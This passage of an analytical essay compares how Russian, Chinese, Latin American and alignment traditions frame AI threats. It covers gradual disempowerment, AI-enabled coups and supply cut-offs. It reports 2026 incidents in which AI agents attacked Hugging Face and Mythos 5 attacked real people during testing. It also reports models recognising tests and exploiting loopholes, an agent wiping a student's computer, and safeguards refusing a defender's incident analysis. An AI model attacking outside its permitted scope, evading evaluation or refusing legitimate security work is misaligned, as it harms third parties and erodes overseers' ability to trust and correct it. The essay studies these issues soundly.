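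Researchers also study governments and small groups that misuse AI to gain power, as Brundage and colleagues did in 2018. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A general who plans a coup today needs thousands of soldiers to go along with it. If machines did the soldiers' work and obeyed only the general, nobody could block the coup by refusing to take part. The coup could succeed precisely because the machines were perfectly aligned with the general's intentions.

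Some alignment researchers deliberately exclude such cases from their own work. They try to make AI systems follow instructions, and leave voters, courts and governance specialists to decide who may give those instructions. This division of labour is sensible as long as someone takes on the second task.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come closer to the concerns of the other literatures than most alignment researchers do. They argue that people could lose control of their own societies without any AI system rebelling and without any sudden leap in what AI can do. Each system might do exactly what its owner asked. They use "alignment" for societies as well as machines, to mean how far a system gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

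1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed, because none of the three can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose both kinds of influence. A company with no human workers has nothing to fear from a strike.
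4. Where harmful behaviour already pays, AI will be better at it. A company that profits from addictive videos could make them more addictive.
5. Damage spreads from one part of society to another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.
6. If economies, cultures and states all drift away from human interests, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events. In the worst case, they could not even keep themselves alive.

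The second and least familiar step is that if AI took over people's work, most people would lose the income that gives companies a reason to serve them. The paper uses the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas serve the customer because the customer has money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, labour's share of national output has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. The warning might come late, because in the paper's simplified model, wages rise while people still do the tasks that AI cannot, then collapse before the last of those tasks disappears.

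Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper compares a state that lives on the profits of AI with a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can neglect its citizens more easily. Even dictators have had to worry that the police might refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated police force would not refuse. In culture, a destructive ideology has always needed living followers, which limited how much it could harm them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology whatever happened to its followers.

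Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to protect people from the economic change, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The state could then reduce the payments with little to fear.

The cultural part of the argument resembles mental war, since in both cases a society slowly loses its ability to decide what it values. The main difference is that gradual disempowerment can happen without an enemy, because companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors and governments adopt it to keep up with other governments. A national AI model would therefore not protect a country from it. If a Brazilian ministry replaced its officials with AI, it would need just as few people with a Brazilian model as with an American one.

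Unlike Ilnitsky, Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measurements that could count against their theory. Researchers could track labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. If AI came to do most office work but labour's share stayed near 60%, the economic part of the argument would look wrong.

The history they rely on is less clear-cut than the six steps suggest. Norway grew rich on oil but remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Institutions can evidently outlast some of the conditions that produced them, though nobody knows for how long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without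 interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because a society whose institutions were failing might struggle to keep building chip factories and power stations, and the process could stall. The claim that the loss would be permanent has the least support, because it requires every attempt at recovery to fail.

*Gradual Disempowerment* said in January 2025 that discussion of AI risk largely focused on deliberate misuse and on misaligned systems that seize power abruptly. Its own subject was then a minority interest but has since become more mainstream, and two of its authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the paper admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome it describes.

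### When the supplier withdraws

English-language safety research covers the risk of a country losing access to AI it relies on much less. No section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers this danger, although Russian scholars had warned of barriers to access in 2021. The report came out four months before the American order that cut off two of Anthropic's models, so it could not have discussed that order. In one of the forewords, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data essential.

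English-language policy researchers write about denying access, but usually from the position of the country that can deny it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats governments' ability to exclude people from advanced chips as an advantage, because it gives them a way to stop dangerous projects. For a hospital in Chile, the same power is a threat. The two views also conflict over open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious users can bypass the safeguards on these models, but for a dependent country they are insurance against losing access, because nobody can switch them off.

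Better alignment would not help here, and alignment researchers can fairly say that this is a problem for specialists in trade and infrastructure. If people came to harm, it would still count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. Some of the research would be straightforward. For example, a team could switch off the foreign AI tools in a region's hospitals during a planned exercise, record which services stopped, and see how many an open-weight model could restore within a day.

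### Whose priorities?

Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist then at the Brookings Institution in Washington, makes a more general criticism. In *A new writing series* (2025), Okolo writes that AI safety reflects a "distinctly Western epistemological framework", meaning Western assumptions about what counts as knowledge and harm. Okolo argues that the field serves technology companies and rich countries, and often puts abstract future scenarios before present harms to marginalised communities. Tests of AI ability have a similar bias. Developers like to report how a model does on the American bar exam, and Okolo would add exams such as the ENEM, which Brazilians take at the end of secondary school. African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences.

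Yong and colleagues' findings support the criticism about language. The rest is harder to measure, because Okolo gives no figures for how much work goes to future risks and how much to present ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some evidence for the complaint, since it dropped bias and privacy from its scope a year after Okolo wrote. But it also has long sections on fraud, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs, which are concrete harms.

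Okolo's complaint is that AI systems misunderstand people or treat them unfairly, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Most security scholars would make a different complaint. Okolo wants affected communities to help set the agenda, whereas Hernández Vargas and Lima want a larger role for the army. Okolo's series covers Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and Oceania. It does not discuss Russia, and it treats China mainly as an exporter of AI that ought to be more transparent. AI safety researchers could adopt all of Okolo's recommendations and still ignore everything in *Voennaya mysl*.

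Alignment researchers can reply that a misaligned system powerful enough to escape control would endanger everyone equally. Kulveit and colleagues write that the disempowerment they describe "would be global and permanent". If they are right, work to prevent it benefits people in every country, regardless of who does it or in what language.

Chinese regulators and Party writers now warn about loss of control too, and they have no wish to serve Western technology companies. Their warnings are a strong reply to the charge that the subject itself is Western. Okolo called existential risks "speculative" in February 2025, which was a common view. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Both behaviors make it harder to tell whether a model is safe, though neither shows that a catastrophe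 is coming.

The reply is weaker as a defence of how researchers choose their priorities, because only the very worst outcomes would affect everyone equally. A chatbot can be safe in English but dangerous in Bengali, and a country that depends on one foreign supplier suffers most when that supplier's model fails. Equal danger is also a reason to give more people a say. If a mistake in a Californian laboratory could kill Peruvians, they have a claim to help decide how much testing is enough, but at present they can't vote for anyone who regulates that laboratory.

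## What does each tradition fail to see?

Scholars in all four traditions write about real dangers, but how each tradition describes threats makes some harms easy to notice and others hard to describe. The five questions from the opening section help identify what each tradition misses, and two cases show how much these omissions matter.

### Four threat models

The table gives the most common answers in each tradition. The Chinese column combines military and civilian authors, and the Latin American column combines officers who write about cognitive warfare with scholars who write about dependence.

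| Question | Russian information confrontation | Chinese national security thinking | Latin American defence studies | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts? | Western states and their helpers | Foreign states and domestic critics, and recently AI systems too | Foreign powers, guerrillas, criminals and suppliers | An AI system with goals nobody intended |
| By what path? | Attacks on networks, beliefs and identity | Manipulation of opinion and of commanders' decisions | Disinformation, and control of technology the region has to buy | The system uses forbidden means and evades oversight |
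| What does it harm? | National identity and the state's freedom to decide | Stability and the Party's authority | Trust in institutions, and independence | People's ability to correct or stop the system |
| Whom or what does the author want to protect? | The Russian state and civilisation | The people, the state and the Party together | Citizens, the nation or the armed forces | Users, or humanity |
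| What remedy follows? | Domestic platforms, education, control of information | Content rules, domestic technology, emergency controls | Monitoring, media literacy, regional technology, treaties | Better training, testing and monitoring |

Most of the remedies follow from the first row. Authors who expect an enemy propose defences against one, and these may be useless against a fault in their own side's equipment.

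### A chatbot that takes a government's side

Suppose most pupils in a country use the same chatbot for homework. Its maker is based in a neighbouring state, and the two countries dispute a stretch of border. When pupils ask who started the last war over that border, the chatbot gives the neighbour's official account.

Ilnitsky would readily classify the chatbot as mental war, the top level of his scheme, because it slowly influences what young people think their country is. He would look for the government behind it and would want domestic AI and better history lessons. Zeng Huafeng would see a threat to national cognitive security and propose much the same. In China the chatbot would probably never reach the pupils, because a public service has to pass a security assessment that covers its content.

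Latin American scholars would probably disagree about the diagnosis. Hernández Vargas and Lima would probably suspect a campaign and assign a cognitive unit to counter it. A scholar of dependence could explain the answers without a campaign. If the neighbour's people have published ten times as much about the war, a model trained on internet text will tend to pick up their version. This explanation is also easy to check by counting the texts.

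An alignment researcher would first ask whether the company wanted the chatbot to give these answers. The researcher could check whether the model already had this slant before the company trained it to behave as an assistant. If the slant was an accident, the chatbot is misaligned and the company has a reason to correct it. If the neighbour's government ordered the slant and the company agreed, the chatbot is doing what the company intends.

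The pupils read the same answer whether the company produced it by accident or on purpose. But a theorist of mental war would probably mistake an accident for an attack, and a researcher who tested only whether the chatbot follows its maker's intentions would count a deliberate attack as a success. The difference matters because a complaint to the company might fix an accident, but if the policy were deliberate, the pupils would need another source.

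The neighbour's account may be true, in which case the pupils have learned something their own textbooks left out. A theorist who measures harm by lost loyalty would object to a true answer as strongly as to a false one. Alignment researchers are better equipped to make this distinction because they study whether models are honest, though a model can honestly repeat an error that is common in its training texts.

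### An agent that nobody told to attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes how agents from the American company OpenAI worked together for several days in July 2026 to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) published its findings on another July incident, in which models it was testing, chiefly Anthropic's Mythos 5, acted without permission against real people outside the test.

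The theory of information confrontation doesn't obviously cover either event, because the attackers were software that no state had sent. Pashentsev's three threat levels don't fit these events either, since nobody had used the agents maliciously. He could classify frightening headlines about the attack as a first-level threat more easily than the attack itself.

Chinese authors already had a category for the incident, since TC260 had listed uncontrollable AI among its risks two years earlier. In an article on *Qiushi*'s website about who is to blame if AI gets out of control, Zhong Yan (2026) accepts that the agents bore no malice and were only trying to complete their task. Zhong compares them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips because making them is its only goal. An alignment researcher could have written that passage, but Zhong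 then blames the American policy of letting the market lead AI development and calls the incident an example of what that policy leads to. The incident is weak evidence against the policy, because a British government institute had similar trouble in its own test the same month.

In Latin America, the engineering faculty of Argentina's army (FIE UNDEF) posted a short notice titled *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. It repeats METR's figures, which are that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and about 700 joined the attack. It adds no analysis, although the incident fits the region's idea of multidimensional security, which includes attacks on computer systems.

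Scholars of dependence would be more interested in what happened at Hugging Face afterwards. In *模型自主发动攻击，OpenAI遭遇史上首次评测失控事故*, a Chinese business news report on the attack, Lü (2026) explains that the company's security team first tried to analyse the evidence with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers. No government had cut off the supply, but the company still could not use its suppliers' models to investigate the attack. This is one of the better arguments for keeping a model that nobody else can restrict.

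Alignment researchers consider these cases central. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the British test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

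The incidents were also unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those to Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs. The testers had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

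### Is there always a person behind the harm?

In both July incidents the responsible organisation said publicly what had happened, which gave outsiders a way to check. If an American company's AI agents had instead broken into a ministry in Beijing, Washington would say that a test had gone wrong. A theorist of information confrontation expects an aggressor to deny everything, so the denial would not change the theorist's mind, and Fedorchenko's method of looking for a sponsor with a hidden aim would turn up plenty of candidates. China might retaliate for an attack that nobody had ordered. A government could also order an attack and blame a runaway agent.

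Outside investigators could reduce both dangers. Two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment. An army seems very unlikely to give foreign investigators the same access to its agents, and a theorist who distrusts every denial would have little reason to ask for it.

Security writers have a good defence for always looking for a person behind the harm. A court can fine a company but can't usefully punish a program. Yu Rui, of a research institute under China's Ministry of Public Security, says that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the people, organisations and platforms behind it must (Li, 2026, *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, a newspaper report on a computing conference). Companies that expect to pay for damage will probably test more carefully. Most documented harm from AI also involves a person who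 wanted it, as the fraud cases show. After the Hugging Face attack, Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Newsweek that people overrate the risk of losing control and that AI is still essentially a tool. The magazine adds that more is at stake as agents begin to carry out tasks.

But responsibility mostly matters after the damage is done. At the same conference, Xu Ke of Tsinghua described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software flaw in an isolated environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and deleted all the data. The student could probably have identified everyone responsible for the agent, but that would not have recovered the data.

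Alignment researchers can make the opposite mistake and treat the machine as the enemy. Zhong cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of the Chinese company Ant Group, says in Li's report that he never worries about how wicked an agent is, because it is clever but naive and very easily misled. If he is right, protecting agents from bad data and ambiguous instructions is more urgent than looking for hidden motives. The British results suggest that such protection isn't enough. Naivety could explain why an agent attacked people it didn't know were real, but Mythos 5 also attacked when it could say that real people would suffer.

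A scheme that allows several causes would help both sides. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary by Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, lists three: malicious people, models that find a forbidden route to their goal, and faulty set-up of the computers around them. Hu writes that the recent incidents don't prove a general loss of control. Hu also writes that behaviour resembling deception doesn't prove humanlike intention, but that the lack of such intention doesn't make the behaviour harmless. An investigator who used this list would have to check all three causes before blaming anyone.

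It also leads to a practical remedy. Hu points out that an instruction not to use the internet is no substitute for cutting the connection. A test computer with no connection would contain a criminal, a misaligned model or a careless engineer's mistake. AISI agrees that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Several other security authors are exceptions to the charge. In *PLA Daily* in August 2026, Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao put loss of control first among the risks of military agents, ahead of moral responsibility and dependence on technology. They explain that an agent becomes less predictable as it becomes more autonomous, and that a misjudgement in battle could set off a catastrophic chain reaction. Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* went further. Pan Jianfeng of 360, a Chinese security company, told Lü that security work must move from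 defending against definite threats to managing uncertainty. Leonenko had a similar worry in Russia in 1995, and Meseguer González and the team of He and Yan come close to the problem in Latin America. Most of these authors mention the problem without making it central to their theory.

### When the state's loss is the people's gain

If the homework chatbot's account of the border war is accurate, the pupils gain and their government loses. A theory that treats the state and the people as a single victim can't describe this outcome. Ilnitsky's concept of the nation, the Chinese doctrine's combination of people and Party, and the Colombian proposal to let the army strengthen national identity all have this problem, which is one reason critics see such concepts as a licence for censorship.

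Security writers can reply that people need a state. A government agency might be able to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has shaped a chatbot, but a pupil can't. When a country loses a war or collapses, its citizens usually suffer more than its ministers do. Qing Yuan also argues that Europe and the United States start from the individual, whereas developing countries see individual rights and the public interest as parts of a whole and care more about a fair chance to develop. This argument has some merit, because people in a town without reliable electricity may reasonably want computing centres before strict privacy law, and rules written in Brussels or Washington may not reflect that.

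Individual and public interests don't always coincide, and a government that says they do has a stake in the answer, so the claim needs evidence from people who are free to disagree. Readers can check whether an author can describe any case in which the author's own government harmed its citizens with AI.

Ilyinsky is at least a partial exception because he warns about surveillance using Chinese systems, and so is Insuasty Rodríguez, who writes about states that manipulate their own societies. Linares Vásquez at least treats mental sovereignty as belonging to citizens, and Reyes Salarichs worries that superintelligence would corrupt whoever owned it.

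### Theories that survive every result

If researchers followed the pupils for a year and found that they had come to prefer the neighbour's account, a believer in mental war could say that the attack was working. If they had not, the believer could say that it would take a generation. If annoyance with the chatbot had made them more patriotic, the believer could say that this too was part of the plan, to provoke the country into isolating itself. Because the theory explains all three results, a ministry cannot use it to tell whether its countermeasures have worked or when to stop paying for them.

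Defenders of the mental war theory can fairly say that some real changes are slow, and that a government that waits for proof of a slow harm might act too late. Historians accept, without controlled trials, that missionaries, schools and cinema changed how nations thought of themselves. But they still look for letters, budgets and dates, and drop an explanation when these don't fit. A theorist of mental war could test the claim about the chatbot in the same way. If the theory is right, there should be orders, payments or contacts between the neighbour's government and the company, and the chatbot's answers should change when that government's policy changes. If the answers came only from an imbalance in the training texts, they should change slowly or not at all.

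Medushevskiy comes closest to this standard, since he admits that some events fit both a hostile and an innocent explanation. Fedorchenko reports experiments that count against his warning about deepfakes.

Alignment researchers have a similar problem. A model that misbehaves in a test is evidence of danger, but one that behaves well might have recognised the test. Someone determined to believe in misalignment could therefore count every result as evidence for it. The subtitle of the Planned Obsolescence essay says the Hugging Face attack "might be the last [warning shot] we get", which no observation could confirm or refute before it was too late.

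The difference is that researchers can rerun a model. Järviniemi and colleagues could change the scenario and ask the model separately about the people it would affect. If Mythos 5 had stopped whenever it could recognise that real people would suffer, the incident would have looked like a misunderstanding. It often didn't stop, so that explanation became less likely. The model may still expect simulations to be simulations, whatever it says when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it frequently gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks it is in a test.

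Researchers still need to know what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. This would test alignment claims more rigorously than they have been tested so far. For example, a developer might retrain the model without the suspect task and see whether the attacks stop.

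### Whose intentions?

AISI defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes alignment research as aiming for systems that "reliably pursue intended goals". Neither phrase specifies whose intentions count.

If an intelligence agency had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, the company would have suffered the same damage. Russian, Chinese and Latin American writers would all have understood the event at once, because it would have had an aggressor, a target and a motive. But the AI agents would have passed an alignment test that checked only whether they did what their operators wanted.

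Chinese rules for controlling agents can have the same weakness. A speaker at the conference described in Li's report proposed that an AI system should not set its own ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, expand its own resources or widen its own permissions. These limits are sensible and would make a system that kept to them much easier to stop, but they don't restrict the person who sets its goals. A ministry could build a national chatbot that obeyed all four and still reported every pupil who asked an awkward question about the border.

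Alignment researchers have a strong reply. In the British test, none of the parties involved (the institute, Anthropic and the people Mythos 5 targeted) wanted what it did, so nobody had to choose between rival intentions. Many accidents will be like this. A testing institute would never start checking whether a model respects a limit if it first had to settle who deserves obedience. If nobody can make an AI system follow instructions, neither a parliament nor a dictator can control it.

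This justifies working on reliability, but who gives the orders matters more as systems become more obedient. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar address this question in their work on coups, as Brundage and colleagues did for surveillance and propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues show how people could lose power even if every system obeyed its owner. These researchers all belong to the same research community, so the criticism applies to a common way of defining the problem, not to everyone who works on it.

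One possible answer is to train models to refuse some orders even from their owners, such as an order to spy on voters or attack a hospital. This creates a conflict inside alignment research, because a model that decides which orders to refuse is partly outside its owner's control. Designers could reduce the conflict by separating refusal from resistance, so that a model could decline to help with a coup but still let its owner switch it off. The owner could then retrain it to obey, so the refusal would only cause a delay, but the delay caused by conscripts refusing to fire on a crowd has sometimes been enough.

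Evaluators could test for this without settling every political question. They could ask the homework chatbot whether its maker had told it to favour one account of the war, and check the answer against the maker's instructions. They could have an agent's operator order it to do something plainly illegal and see what it does. They could also require developers to publish which takes priority when the company's instructions, the customer's instructions and the law conflict. A government that wanted a secret propaganda tool would ignore such a rule, but other countries could at least learn something from its refusal to publish.

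### Does treating AI as a security matter speed up the race?

Kong, Chen and Sun describe loss of control as a possible catastrophe, but they begin their article by calling for the armed forces to build military agents faster and seize the commanding heights of military change. They write that ignoring the risks won't do, and that stopping for fear of them would be even worse. They also want safeguards throughout development and people in the decision loop. An army can reasonably want both speed and safeguards, but a safeguard that takes a year to test will be hard to defend to a commander who has read that speed decides wars.

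A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how security warnings can affect such a choice. Suppose a general must either use a new AI system now or test it for six more months. A serious failure would cause 100 units of harm. Testing lowers the probability of that failure from 5% to 1%, which prevents 4 units of expected harm. But a rival might gain a decisive lead in those six months, and that would do 50 units of harm.

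| What the general believes | Harm that testing prevents | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has a 5% chance of gaining the lead | 4 | 2.5 | Test |
| The rival has a 10% chance | 4 | 5 | Use it now |
| The rival has a 10% chance, and failure is twice as likely with or without tests | 8 | 5 | Test |

Only the general's opinion of the rival changes between the first row and the second. A stream of articles about the enemy's progress could change it, even if nobody learned anything new about the machine. The rival's general would notice the early deployment and make the same calculation with a higher estimate. Warnings about the system itself have the opposite effect, as the third row shows. So treating AI as a security matter can speed the race or slow it, depending on whether authors make people more afraid of a rival or of the technology.

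The third result, however, reverses if half the harm from a failure would fall on other countries and the general ignores that half. Testing then prevents only 4 units of harm that the general cares about, so using the system now again seems better. Fear of the technology reliably slows a race only if each side considers the harm its accidents would do to others, which usually requires an agreement.

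Qing Yuan argues that treating AI too broadly as a security matter has reduced trust between the great powers and made it hard for them to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. This is plausible, but Qing is talking about American export controls, which China has an obvious interest in ending. Zhong complains that the United States pays too little attention to *anquan* in AI, and ends by opposing countries that stretch the concept of national *anquan*. An English translator would write "safety" in the first complaint and "security" in the second, which makes the two quite consistent, since the United States could test its models more strictly and also restrict fewer exports.

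Security thinking is only one cause of the race, and perhaps not the main one. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers even if no military were interested in AI. Alignment researchers may also add to the pressure, because people who hear that superintelligence could overpower humanity may conclude that their own country should build it first. Reyes Salarichs's account of a race to superintelligence could be read as a reason to slow down or to speed up.

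Secrecy may do more harm than speed. Lü reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI accepted responsibility within a week. Other companies could then check their own tests for similar behaviour, and researchers in Britain, China and the United States discussed the same facts. An army whose AI agents attacked a foreign network would be far more likely to classify the incident, so its rival might make the same mistake a year later with a more capable system.

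In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They did so because both treated nuclear weapons as the most serious of security matters. A similar agreement on AI agents would require officials on both sides to accept that an attack can happen without anyone ordering it. It would be of little use between governments whose advisers think every reported accident is a cover story.
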